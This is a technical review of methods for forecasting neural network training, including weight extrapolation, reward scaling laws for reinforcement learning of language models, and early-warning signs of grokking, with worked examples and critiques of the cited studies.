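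Fitting several weights together can fix this. Suppose a second weight stays at 1.00 throughout. The fit can then use it as a constant, which gives the rule that the next value of the first weight is 0.5 times its current value plus 0.3 times the second weight. This rule matches all three snapshots and correctly forecasts 0.603.

For a whole network, the full matrix would be impossibly large. AlexNet, an image classifier with 57 million weights, would need more than 3 × 10¹⁵ entries. A method called dynamic mode decomposition instead describes the snapshots as a sum of a few patterns, each of which grows or shrinks by a factor λ at every step. The forecast becomes

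wᵢ₊τ = ΦΛ^τΦ⁺wᵢ

where the columns of Φ are the patterns, Λ contains their factors, and Φ⁺wᵢ measures how much of each pattern the current weights contain. Five snapshots give at most four patterns. A pattern with λ = 0.9 shrinks to 59% of its size in five steps, while one with λ = 1.2 grows about 2.5-fold, so an error in λ can quickly ruin a forecast.

Early Koopman methods replaced every weight with its forecast. In tests by Wang and colleagues on fully connected networks with two, four and six layers, this approach tended to fail as the networks got deeper.

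### Keeping only the plausible forecasts

Predictive Differential Training uses the same kind of fit but accepts the forecast for a weight only if it passes two tests. The predicted change must be larger than the change from one epoch of ordinary training, but no more than τ times as large. It must also have the same sign as that ordinary change at every stage of the forecast. If an ordinary epoch moves a weight from 0.500 to 0.498 and τ is 5, an acceptable forecast lies below 0.498 but no lower than 0.490. Weights that fail either test keep their ordinary update.

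Wang and colleagues normally used the last five epochs to forecast five steps ahead. They measured how much sooner a network reached the best results of ordinary training, including the time spent on forecasting:

| Network | Weights | Time saved, training loss | Time saved, validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully convolutional network | 3.9 million | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| AlexNet | 57 million | 37.0% | 34.7% |
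| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 19.4% | 24.1% |
| ViT-Base | 86.4 million | 10.2% | 17.9% |
| ViT-Huge | 632 million | 9.9% | 10.9% |

The first two networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and the others on ImageNet, so the smaller savings could come from the larger networks, the harder task or both. The share of forecasts that passed the tests generally fell during training, and fell especially fast in the ImageNet runs.

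Choosing which forecasts to accept was essential. When Wang and colleagues accepted the same share of forecasts at random, the weights often grew until the computation broke down. They also tried accepting all the forecasts whenever the validation loss was falling, but AlexNet's loss soon surged and did not recover when ordinary training resumed.

The time savings are real, but they don't show that the forecasts are accurate. The tests compare a forecast with one ordinary step, never with the weights that ordinary training would have reached several steps later. Some of the benefit may come from taking larger steps. In a demonstration with six variables, the method cut the steps needed to reach a target from 53 to 27, but tripling the learning rate for three of the variables cut them to 25 without any forecasting. In another test, AlexNet trained with momentum at a low learning rate never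 got its training loss below 0.86, while Predictive Differential Training reached 0.54. Speeding up randomly chosen weights did not work nearly as well, so choosing which weights to speed up clearly helps, whether or not the predicted values are right. Because training is sensitive to small disturbances early on, a run with early jumps may also end up with quite different weights, even if its loss is as good.

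### Testing each jump before taking it

Leap+Verify loads the predicted weights, measures their loss on held-out data, and makes the jump only if this loss is lower than the current one. Otherwise training continues as if nothing had happened. McEntire tested the idea on two language models trained from scratch for 2,000 updates, with five seeds each: GPT-2 with 124 million weights, and a model with 1.5 billion weights that uses the architecture of Qwen 2.5. The linear forecast extends the change over the last 50 updates:

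θₜ₊ₖ = θₜ + (K/50)(θₜ − θₜ₋₅₀)

McEntire also sorted the checkpoints into three groups by how much the model's responses to 100 fixed sentences had changed since the previous checkpoint. Checkpoints with the largest changes were "chaotic", those with the smallest were "stable", and the rest were "transition". Leap+Verify makes no forecast at chaotic checkpoints. Elsewhere, the linear forecast lowered the loss this often:

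| Updates ahead | GPT-2, transition | GPT-2, stable | Qwen, transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.3% | 24.3% | 37.2% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| 25 | 0.7% | 5.8% | 22.9% |

At 100 updates ahead, the figure for Qwen was 6.2%.

McEntire tested jumps on saved checkpoints and did not train a model with them, but the acceptance rates give a rough idea of the possible savings. The Qwen runs averaged about 12 transition checkpoints. With one jump attempted at each, jumps of 5 updates would save about 23 of the 2,000 updates. Jumps of 50 updates, which passed 17.8% of the time, would save about 110, or 5.5%. The computation needed to test the jumps would reduce these savings.

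Under a looser test, a jump passes if it leaves the loss within 5% of its current value. Nearly all linear forecasts passed at 5 updates ahead, but the persistence forecast, which leaves the weights unchanged, would also pass. Passing this test is therefore little evidence that the linear forecasts had any skill.

Chaotic checkpoints made up 64% of the Qwen runs and 4% of the GPT-2 runs. McEntire concludes that larger models are more predictable at suitable moments but have fewer such moments. Very short runs of two models with different architectures are weak evidence for this, especially as the thresholds came from GPT-2 and may not suit the larger Qwen model.

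McEntire also reports a "universal momentum catastrophe". Forecasting GPT-2's weights 5 updates ahead from Adam's running averages of the gradient gave a loss of 201, compared with an actual loss of 1.64. An error in the published formula would be a simpler explanation. Adam multiplies the ratio of these averages by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights, but the formula adds the ratio itself. With a learning rate of 0.00005, the jump would be 20,000 times too large and in the wrong direction. If the code matches the formula, the failure isn't evidence about whether momentum helps to predict weights.

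### Learning a flow from finished runs

Gradient Flow Matching treats training as continuous motion through weight space. Shou, Ding and Gao (2025), in *Gradient Flow Matching for Learning Update Dynamics in Neural Network Training*, rescale the time in each run so that it goes from 0 to 1, and train a network v(w, t) to give the velocity of the weights w at time t. Within the prefix, it learns to match the change from one checkpoint to the next. After the prefix, it learns to match the straight displacement from the last visible checkpoint to the final weights. An extra penalty discourages errors in the predicted end point. To forecast a new run, the method starts at the last visible checkpoint and takes many small steps of size h until t reaches 1:

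w(t + h) = w(t) + h v(w(t), t)

In the main experiment, the forecasters learned from 60 finished CIFAR-10 runs and then forecast 40 others. They saw the first five snapshots of each run and predicted its weights at epoch 199. Shou, Ding and Gao measured both the squared error in the weights and the classification loss of a network with the predicted weights:

| Method | Weight error, convolutional | Loss, convolutional | Weight error, transformer | Loss, transformer |
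|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection | 0.421 | 2.37 | 0.054 | 2.23 |
| LFD-2 | 0.421 | 2.38 | 0.054 | 2.23 |
| Weight Nowcaster | 0.365 | 3.61 | not run | not run |
| Gradient Flow Matching | 0.485 | 3.37 | 0.043 | 1.12 |

A network that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30. All four forecasts for convolutional networks had a higher loss than this. The Weight Nowcaster had the smallest weight error of the four but the highest loss. For transformers, Gradient Flow Matching halved the loss while reducing the weight error by only about a fifth.

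The effect of an error in the forecast weights on the loss depends on the error's direction as well as its size. Near a minimum, an error of size e in a direction with curvature S raises the loss by about ½Se². If e is 0.1, the increase is 1.0 when S is 200 but only 0.0005 when S is 0.1. Two forecasts that are equally far from the true weights can therefore have very different losses.

The transformer result is promising, but a forecaster that needs 60 finished runs saves compute only if it works on many new ones. A second experiment used regression problems with two weights, and the correct weights had a variance of only 0.01 around the same two values in every problem. Gradient Flow Matching predicted the final weights with a squared error of 0.013 to 0.021, and did almost as well from the initial weights alone, but always guessing those two values would have worked about as well.

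### Which weights are predictable

In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (August 2026), Wang, Tang and Qi measured how regularly the weights move during training. They used 30 CIFAR-10 runs, which combined five architectures with six optimizer settings, and the public checkpoints of the Pythia language models. From the last five movements between checkpoints, they tried to predict the total movement over the next five intervals. Those five intervals cover 5 epochs for CIFAR-10, a tenth of the run, and 5,000 updates for Pythia, about 3.5% of the run.

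One simple measure of predictability is sign agreement, the share of weights whose next movement has the same sign as their last one. If weights moved at random, agreement would average 0.5. Normalization parameters and biases had higher agreement than the large weight matrices in 29 of 32 runs, and a Koopman fit predicted their direction better than that of the matrices in all 32. The same ordering held at all 123 checkpoints tested in each of six Pythia models, which ranged from 14 million to 1.4 billion weights. However, normalization parameters and biases make up only 0.06% of Pythia-70M.

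In that model's large matrices, agreement fell below 0.5 early in training and later reached 0.43. At this spacing, weights were more likely to reverse direction than to continue, so extending the last movement in a straight line gets the direction wrong more often than right. Jitter can produce this effect, because a weight that varies independently around a fixed value tends to fall after rising to an unusually high value. The expected agreement for such a weight is one third.

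Wang, Tang and Qi also calculated the part of the next movement that no combination of the last five can reproduce. The residual r is the length of that part divided by the length of the whole movement. Any forecast built from those five movements has a cosine of at most √(1 − r²) with the true direction, so the limit is 0.71 when r is 0.7.

Most of each matrix had a high residual, but some groups of weights, such as those of one neuron or one attention head, had a much lower one. These predictable groups made up about 6% of the measurements. In the feed-forward layers of two Pythia models, a group typically stayed predictable for only one checkpoint. In Pythia-70M's attention matrices, the share of predictable rows rose and fell in one layer after another, peaking at 42% of one layer's rows at update 84,000. A forecaster would have to identify these groups while they are still predictable,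 but the residual is known only after the next movement.

Predictable weight movement isn't always useful. Weight decay makes the movement easier to predict because it steadily pulls the weights toward zero. In one image transformer, doubling an already strong weight decay increased predictability but reduced accuracy from about 75.5% to 70.7%.

### Allowing for chance

Small groups can have low residuals by chance. Five past movements span up to five dimensions, so they capture a sizable part of even a random movement in a group of 16 weights. The expected residual for a random movement is about √(11/16), or 0.83, compared with 0.997 in a group of 1,000. In the CIFAR-10 runs, 31% of the groups of 16 within the large matrices had a residual below 0.7, but chance accounted for about 25 of those 31 percentage points.

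To correct for this, Wang, Tang and Qi shuffled the weights among groups of the same size, keeping each weight's history intact, and recalculated the residuals. They set the threshold so that 5% of the shuffled groups fell below it, then reported how far the share of real groups below it exceeded 5%. An excess means that weights in real groups move together more predictably than weights in random groups.

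The number of predictable groups can fall because the threshold changes, even when the real groups are no harder to predict. Between updates 19,000 and 20,000 of Pythia-70M, the number in the attention matrices fell from 51 to 3, although the typical residual of real groups stayed near 0.995. The threshold had dropped from 0.994 to 0.720 because about 1% of the weights were making large coordinated movements, and the shuffling had spread those weights across the random groups.

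Wang, Tang and Qi also used their results to forecast weights during training. They trained two image transformers with three seeds each, replacing a weight with its forecast only if the forecast passed a test. When every weight was eligible, they replaced about 24% of them and improved accuracy by 0.62 and 0.73 percentage points. When only normalization parameters, biases and similar vectors were eligible, they replaced less than 1% and improved accuracy by 0.94 and 0.87 points. The experiment was small and did not measure time saved, but it suggests that applying fewer forecasts can work better.

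### Does training stay in a small subspace?

If weight updates stayed within a few fixed directions, a forecaster would have to predict only a few numbers. Two papers from 2018 offer some evidence that updates behave this way. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer reported that gradients come to lie mostly in the few directions where the loss curves most. Li and colleagues showed that networks can learn well when their updates are confined to a random subspace with far fewer dimensions than the network has weights.

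In 2024, Song, Ahn and Yun challenged the usual reading of the first result. The loss stopped falling when they restricted updates to the sharply curved directions, but training worked about as well as before when they removed those directions from the updates. This fits Liu and colleagues' river valley model of the loss, in which the sharply curved directions run across the valley and lasting progress comes from moving along it. A subspace can therefore contain most of the gradient without containing the movement that a forecaster needs to predict.

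In the Pythia measurements, motion was low-dimensional only in parts of the network and at certain times. A residual of 0.995 means that the last five movements captured only about 1% of the squared length of the next one, so most attention heads were moving in directions that their recent movements did not span. Late in training, however, updates to some of Pythia-70M's deeper attention matrices used only about 1% of the available dimensions, compared with roughly 75% in the feed-forward layers.

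Weights that stay in a small, known subspace would still be hard to extrapolate if they kept reversing direction within it. Straighter paths would be easier to extend, and researchers have reported nearly linear ones in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a language model for answers that a program can check.

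## Forecasting reinforcement learning of language models

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to improve a language model's reasoning. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program checks them, for example by comparing the final number with a known solution. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, each answer's score is its reward minus the average reward of all the answers to that problem, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely and those of low-scoring answers less likely. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

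Researchers have tried to forecast the reward, which is usually the share of correct answers, and the weights, so that they can skip the rest of the run. Linear forecasts of weights often fail within 25 updates in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) they have produced good models hundreds of updates ahead.

### One direction for each tensor

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, introduced a method called RELEX. It forecasts each tensor (a block of weights, such as one matrix) separately:

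1. Subtract the starting weights W₀ from the weights at every observed update t, which gives the changes Δₜ = Wₜ − W₀.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find the main direction v, the single direction that accounts for as much of these changes as possible.
3. Measure the progress along it at each update, cₜ = Δₜ · v, and fit a straight line, c = at + b.
4. Extend the line to a later update T and predict the weights W₀ + (aT + b)v.

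Suppose a tensor has only two weights and its main direction is (0.6, 0.8). If progress is 0.010 at update 25, 0.021 at update 50 and 0.029 at update 75, the fitted line rises by 0.00038 per update and reaches 0.191 at update 500. RELEX then adds 0.115 to the first weight's starting value and 0.153 to the second's.

Wei and colleagues trained three Qwen models for 500 updates on MATH, a collection of competition problems. For most tensors, the line had an R² above 0.98, meaning that it accounted for over 98% of the variation in progress. The extrapolated models scored almost the same on the MATH test as the fully trained ones:

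| Weights in the model | Share of run observed | Before RLVR | After full RLVR | RELEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 15% | 48.2% | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| 4 billion | 15% | 64.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| 8 billion | 20% | 73.9% | 88.5% | 87.4% |

Much of the improvement came early. RELEX's forecast of the smallest model at update 100, made from the first 75 updates, already scored 67.8%, so the remaining 400 updates added less than 4 points. Wei and colleagues tried observing 50, 75, 100 and 125 updates, and the scores at update 500 differed by 1.2 to 3.0 points, depending on the model. The table uses the best choice for each model, which a forecaster would not have known in advance.

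The choice mattered far more when they extended the lines to update 1,000, twice the length of the real runs:

| Updates observed | 1.5 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.3% | 78.3% | 22.7% |
| 75 | 68.4% | 73.6% | 50.4% |
| 100 | 71.2% | 61.3% | 82.4% |
| 125 | 71.6% | 50.9% | 85.6% |

Observing more of the run improved the forecasts for two of the models and made them much worse for the third. Wei and colleagues suggest that the main direction drifts during training, by different amounts in different models.

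### Good scores from the wrong weights

The predicted weights are far from the true ones. For the smallest model at update 500, the predicted change was on average 2.7 times as long as the true change and had a cosine similarity of only 0.35 with it. At those values, the error is about 2.5 times as long as the true change, so a forecast that the weights would stay at their starting values would have been more accurate.

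The high R² is also weaker evidence of a straight path than it seems, because a random walk can produce one too. When many thousands of weights take random steps with no preferred direction, singular value decomposition still finds a main direction. Progress along it follows a quarter of a sine wave, which a straight line fits with an R² of about 0.96. If RELEX observed 75 updates of this random walk, its forecast for update 500 would be 2.5 times as long as the true change and have a cosine similarity of 0.35 with it. These values almost exactly match the measured ones, so most of the movement in the real weights may also be random.

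A random walk can't explain the test scores, however. Some of the movement that RELEX extends must be useful, and the rest apparently does little harm until the extrapolation goes too far. Wei and colleagues say that using the main direction filters out noise, but this made only a modest difference. Fitting a line to the raw weights instead gave 70.7% at update 500, compared with 71.6% with the filter. Using a straight line mattered more, since a cubic curve gave 0.1%.

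### Straight lines through two checkpoints

In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a line to each weight separately in 12 RLVR runs, which used three training algorithms and models of 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights. The median R² ranged from 0.73 to 0.87. A single weight on a random walk has an average R² of about 0.44, so these runs show a trend. A trend is easier to see in a longer run because steady drift grows in proportion to time, while random wandering grows only with the square root of time.

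A supervised run had a median R² of 0.43, about what a random walk would give. But its learning rate was 1,000 times that of most of the RLVR runs, so the type of training may not explain the whole difference. In RLVR, the normalization parameters followed the least linear paths, although they are among the easiest weights to forecast in supervised training.

The model's outputs changed steadily too. Wang and colleagues took a fixed set of solutions written by the original model and measured the probability that each later checkpoint assigned to every token. The log probabilities of words such as "wait" and "but" rose almost linearly, while those of tokens in routine arithmetic hardly changed.

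This suggests two ways to forecast a later model from checkpoints at updates t₀ and t₁. Weight extrapolation predicts

W(t) = W(t₀) + [(t − t₀)/(t₁ − t₀)] × [W(t₁) − W(t₀)]

Output extrapolation applies the same formula to the scores the model gives to each possible next token. If a token's score is 2.0 at update 0 and 2.3 at update 300, the forecast for update 900 is 2.9. Output extrapolation has to run both checkpoints to generate each token, whereas weight extrapolation produces one ordinary model.

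Output extrapolation did better than the model from standard training on all four tests:

| Test | Standard RLVR | Output extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 41.9% | 44.6% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 31.4% | 33.3% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 88.0% | 89.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 17.9% | 19.8% |

Part of the coding gain may come from the model recovering lost ability. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, the model scored 27% to 29% on LiveCodeBench with standard training.

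With weight extrapolation, accuracy rose and then fell as the forecasts reached further ahead. Among forecasts made from the checkpoints at updates 0 and 300, the one for about update 900 had the highest accuracy on AIME 2024. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to errors in the estimated slope, which are multiplied by three in a forecast for update 900 and by five in a forecast for update 1,500.

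Returning to real training between jumps keeps these errors small. One schedule alternated 20 real updates with 100 extrapolated ones and passed 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real updates, 6.1 times fewer than the 1,100 needed in standard training. Reaching 40% required a more conservative schedule, which reduced the number of real updates by a factor of only 1.6. For the same number of real updates, alternating improved every mathematics score, but coding scores rose at two of the four lengths tested and fell at the other two.

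### Why the paths might be nearly straight

Wang and colleagues found that a low learning rate can't be the main reason the weights follow straight paths. A low rate could keep the weights in a region where the network behaves almost linearly, but the paths stayed just as straight with a learning rate ten times higher, and weights that changed by more than 5% still had an average R² above 0.7. Replacing the AdamW optimizer with plain gradient descent or starting from a model with no earlier fine-tuning also made little difference.

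They attribute the straightness to noise in the reward. Training rewards every token that led to a correct final answer, including mistakes that the model later corrected. Over many answers, these accidental rewards mostly cancel, leaving a steady push toward patterns that are common in successful answers.

To test this, they added noise to supervised training by randomly reversing the sign of the loss on some tokens. The median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58, then fell when they added more noise. The result supports their explanation, but 0.58 is well below the values in RLVR, so noise probably accounts for only part of the effect.

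Wang and colleagues also prove that the average GRPO gradient stays close to a fixed direction multiplied by √(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. They assume lazy training, which already implies nearly linear behaviour, and their proof concerns the average gradient, so it doesn't show that noise is the cause. As p rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the multiplier rises from 0.5 to 2, so the weights could follow a straight path while moving four times as fast at the end. A forecast based on constant speed would then fall short.

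Wei and colleagues studied only Qwen models trained on mathematics with GRPO. Wang and colleagues covered more models and algorithms, as well as training on instruction following, but tested extrapolation on checkpoints from only one series. NExt, a rival method, does not assume that progress along the main direction is linear, and trains a network to predict it.

### A sigmoid for the reward

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the reward directly, with an S-shaped curve:

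R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, here in GPU-hours, and R is the share of correct answers on problems held out from training. R₀ is R at the start, and A is the ceiling R approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which R has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply R rises.

In the largest run, a model with 8 billion weights, the fitted values were A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909. If R₀ is 0.30, the law gives:

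| GPU-hours | Share correct |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.372 |
| 10,909 | 0.473 |
| 25,000 | 0.577 |
| 50,000 | 0.621 |
| 100,000 | 0.637 |

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, leaving out the first 1,500, and the rest of the run, up to 100,000 GPU-hours, followed it closely. For a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours also predicted the results up to 45,000.

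They prefer the sigmoid to a power law, A − D/C^B, because the sigmoid's forecasts depend less on which part of the run is used for the fit. A power law fitted between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours put the ceiling at 1.0, which would mean solving every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the ceiling to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 over both ranges, and the real curve levelled off near 0.65. The two curves have the same form at high compute, but a power law has no slow start, so early data distort its fit.

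The extrapolation to 100,000 GPU-hours is an easier test than it sounds, because most of the learning happened before the halfway point. In the example, the share correct rises by only 0.016 after that, so a persistence forecast would also have been close. Khatri and colleagues found that the fitted ceiling varied by up to 0.015 between three independent runs of a smaller experiment.

The law is more useful for choosing between recipes whose curves cross. Allowing the model to write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised the fitted ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645 but raised C_mid from 2,542 to 11,272. If both runs start at 0.30, the run with the longer limit would reach 0.42 at 8,000 GPU-hours, compared with 0.58 for the shorter, and would overtake it at about 35,000.

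### Ceilings that a short run cannot show

A forecaster needs a reliable estimate of the ceiling to choose the right recipe early. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that short runs do not provide one. They trained small language models on human chess games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then used RLVR on chess puzzles. Most of their runs ended before the reward began to level off, so the data were consistent with many different ceilings.

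For example, suppose that two runs have R₀ = 0.30 and B = 2. One has a ceiling of 0.60 and a C_mid of 10,000, while the other has a ceiling of 0.90 and a C_mid of 14,100. At 4,000 GPU-hours, they reach 0.341 and 0.345, a difference that ordinary noise would hide. At 100,000 GPU-hours, they reach 0.597 and 0.888.

This is consistent with the success of Khatri and colleagues, because their fits included the bend in the curve. The fit to the largest run used 50,000 GPU-hours, or 4.6 times C_mid, and the fit to Scout used 16,000, or 3.8 times C_mid. According to the fitted curves, the models had already made about 90% of their total gain by those points.

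Shen and colleagues could estimate ceilings only for their models with 20 million weights. The estimates ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, and models with a lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings. The team judged that estimating where the larger models level off would take about ten times more RLVR compute per run.

### Forecasting the reward from pretraining

For the part of the curve before it levels off, Shen and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a straight line in the logarithm of compute. They then predicted the line from the pretrained model:

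R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C/C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of weights and T the number of pretraining tokens. C is measured in arithmetic operations, and C_ref is a reference amount of 10²⁰. f gives the reward at C_ref and rises as the loss falls. g gives the reward added by each tenfold increase in compute, and depends mostly on T and less on N.

This forecast doesn't need the early part of the reinforcement learning run. Shen and colleagues predicted each of 36 runs after fitting f and g to the other 35. The typical error was 0.010 when they used the measured pretraining loss and 0.019 when they predicted that loss too. When they fitted f and g without any runs of the largest model, which has 680 million weights, the error for those runs was 0.048. Predictions for even larger models could be worse.

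The law forecasts the level of the reward better than its rise during a run. When the pretraining loss was also predicted, a flat line at the run's average reward was closer than the forecast for more than half of the runs. Shen and colleagues point out that some of these curves were nearly flat, which makes this a harsh comparison. With the measured loss, which a developer can obtain before starting RLVR, most forecasts beat the flat line.

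The same pattern appeared in a billion-weight language model trained on mathematical text. Checkpoints with more pretraining reached higher rewards and improved faster. All 14 checkpoints came from a single pretraining run, so this experiment does not test whether the law holds for other model sizes or kinds of data.

### Two laws that fit equally well

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) offers a theory of why both laws work. In this theory, a language model first selects a strategy and then carries it out. The theory assumes that the model soon stops getting better at carrying out strategies, so later training only raises u, the probability of selecting a valid one.

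In their equations, u grows at a rate proportional to u²(1 − u)² when there is a single training problem and the penalty for departing from the original model is negligible. Growth is slow at first because the model rarely tries a valid strategy, and slow at the end because few failures remain to learn from. Growth is almost eight times as fast at u = 0.5 as at u = 0.1.

Cheng and colleagues prove that both a sigmoid and a straight line in log compute stay close to this growth over a limited range. The error grows at most with the square of the range, and they calculate that it stays below 1% for ranges of up to 30%. The theory explains why a sigmoid should fit part of a run once the model can carry out its strategies well. It does not guarantee that the fitted A is the true ceiling, because a curve can fit well over a limited range and still level off at the wrong height.

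In their experiments, the quality of the early fit did not show which law to use. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on mathematics, and another copy on mathematics and coding. Both laws fitted the first 200 updates with an average R² above 0.99. They then continued training to update 350, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off as the sigmoid predicted.

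Forecasts were also reliable for mathematics tests and for the average over all tests, but much less reliable for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues tested their law mainly on the same kind of problems used in training, so their results provide less evidence about how well a forecast transfers to other abilities.

### Controlled recipes and public runs

Curve fitting has done poorly at forecasting the reward curves of varied public runs. In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, the best curve-fitting method had a skill of 0.13, compared with 0.43 for the best language model.

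Part of the contrast comes from measuring skill relative to the persistence forecast. In the earlier example, the persistence forecast at 50,000 GPU-hours was off by 0.016, so a forecast off by only 0.01 would have a skill of about 0.4.

Measurement noise also differs. Khatri and colleagues averaged over 16,000 answers for each point, 16 to each of the same 1,000 problems. If the answers were independent and half were correct, the standard error would be about 0.004. A public run might log only the reward on its current training batch. With 64 answers in the batch, the standard error would be about 0.06, and changes in problem difficulty between batches would add more noise.

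The most important difference is probably that the smooth laws describe stable recipes. Khatri and colleagues spent much of their study finding a stable recipe. Their original baseline broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and their version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after 6,000. A sigmoid fitted before such a breakdown would predict further improvement, because the fitted curve cannot fall.

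In their experiments, the share of answers cut off at the length limit was a better sign of instability than the shape of the reward curve. Training usually became unstable when 10% to 15% of answers were cut off. In the stable runs with the same model, the share stayed below 5% for most of training. Someone forecasting a public run can use this share only if the log records it.

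## Forecasting changes in ability and behaviour

A good forecast of the loss can still miss a sudden change in what a model does. Researchers have looked for early signs of such changes, mostly in grokking, where the change is sharpest. In grokking, a small network may fit its training data within a few hundred updates but generalize only thousands of updates later.

A sign of a coming change can serve as a forecast only with a rule for when to raise an alarm, such as when some quantity passes 20. The lead time is the number of updates between the alarm and the change. An alarm raised at the first update of every run would never miss a change and would have the longest possible lead time, so a lead time means little without the rate of false alarms in runs that never change.

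### Oscillations and hidden progress

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, studied how much the loss fluctuates at the start of training. They trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 97 with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. For each run, they removed the smooth trend from the training loss over the first 400 updates and measured the variance of what remained. Plotted against learning rate and weight decay, this variance showed a pattern similar to that of the accuracy on new examples after 10,000 updates. One of their networks fitted its training data before update 300 and generalized near update 7,000, so a sign in the first 400 updates would come thousands of updates before generalization.

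Comparing two maps gives neither a threshold nor a count of misses and false alarms. High learning rates also increased the oscillations without producing grokking. Notsawo and colleagues counted every run that generalized as grokking, even without a delay, so the oscillations may simply indicate settings under which the network learns well.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) analysed the inner workings of a transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 and found that it represents numbers as waves of a few frequencies. They then went back through the run and measured the training loss with those frequencies removed from the network's outputs. This loss began to rise long before the test loss fell, which means that the network was already relying on the general method while it still appeared only to memorize. This is good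 evidence of hidden progress, but they identified the frequencies from the finished network, so a forecaster with only the prefix would not know which ones to remove.

### Curvature across the direction of travel

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, proposed a sign that needs no knowledge of the solution. Take a training step on minibatch A and then one on minibatch B, return to the starting weights, and take the two steps in the opposite order. If the loss has no curvature, both orders lead to the same point. The commutator defect measures the gap between the two end points:

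D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ ‖ηg_B‖)

Here g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two minibatches. For a single weight with gradient 2 and curvature 10 on A, and gradient 1 and curvature 30 on B, the defect is |30 × 2 − 10 × 1| / (2 × 1) = 25.

The gap lay almost entirely outside the few directions in which the attention weights had been moving, so Xu describes it as curvature across the direction of travel. But in a network with 290,000 weights, a random vector would also lie almost entirely outside those directions. The small part of the gap inside them was two to three times as large as expected by chance.

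Xu's alarm goes off when the defect is above 20 and is also more than ten times its value at the start of training. In 12 runs on four arithmetic tasks, it went off 600 to 1,600 updates (1,117 on average) before test accuracy reached 90%. The networks reached that accuracy after about 1,900 to 3,400 updates, depending on the task. On two harder tasks, the defect rose to 30 to 50 times its starting value, but the networks never generalized. In the runs that grokked, it eventually rose by a factor of at least 513, but the early parts of the curves overlapped, so a forecaster could not have told the two groups apart when the alarm went off.

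The defect can rise even when the curvature doesn't. If both gradients in the example shrink to a tenth of their size, as gradients tend to do once a network has fitted its training data, the defect goes from 25 to 250 with the curvature unchanged. This may be why networks that only memorize can set off the alarm.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, tested the same threshold on two new tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and the other task concerns the depth of nested parentheses. The alarm came before grokking in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked and in at least 14 of the 15 parenthesis runs. The remaining SCAN run grokked without any alarm. Only one run on each task failed to grok, so these experiments provide almost no evidence about false alarms.

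They also show that the alarm is a poor guide to when a network will grok. In two SCAN runs with the same learning rate, the alarm went off at update 1,500 in both, but one network grokked at update 4,000 and the other at update 16,000. In two parenthesis runs with the same learning rate, the alarm went off at update 1,000 in one and 13,500 in the other, but the first network grokked later, at update 44,000 compared with 29,000 for the second.

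Xu fitted the SCAN lead times with the formula 0.149 × T^1.18, where T is the update at which the network groks. The formula explained 99% of the variation, but the lead time is T minus the time of the alarm, and most alarms came early, so the lead time was bound to follow T closely. For any run that groks after about update 39,000, the formula implies that the alarm would come before training starts.

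### Spectral entropy

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measured how evenly a network uses the dimensions of its last hidden layer. They ran 512 training examples through the network and calculated how much the layer's outputs varied along each of d independent directions. If pₖ is the share of the total variance along direction k, the normalized spectral entropy is

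H = −(Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ) / ln d

With four directions, the entropy is 1 when each has an equal share of the variance, 0.68 when the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and 0 when one direction has all the variance.

In ten runs by Truong and colleagues on addition modulo 97, the entropy fell from about 0.78 to an average of 0.609 at grokking, which came around update 14,360. The values in individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so in the runs with above-average values, the network generalized before the entropy had fallen to 0.609. This contradicts the paper's claim that 0.609 is a critical threshold that the entropy crosses before grokking in every run.

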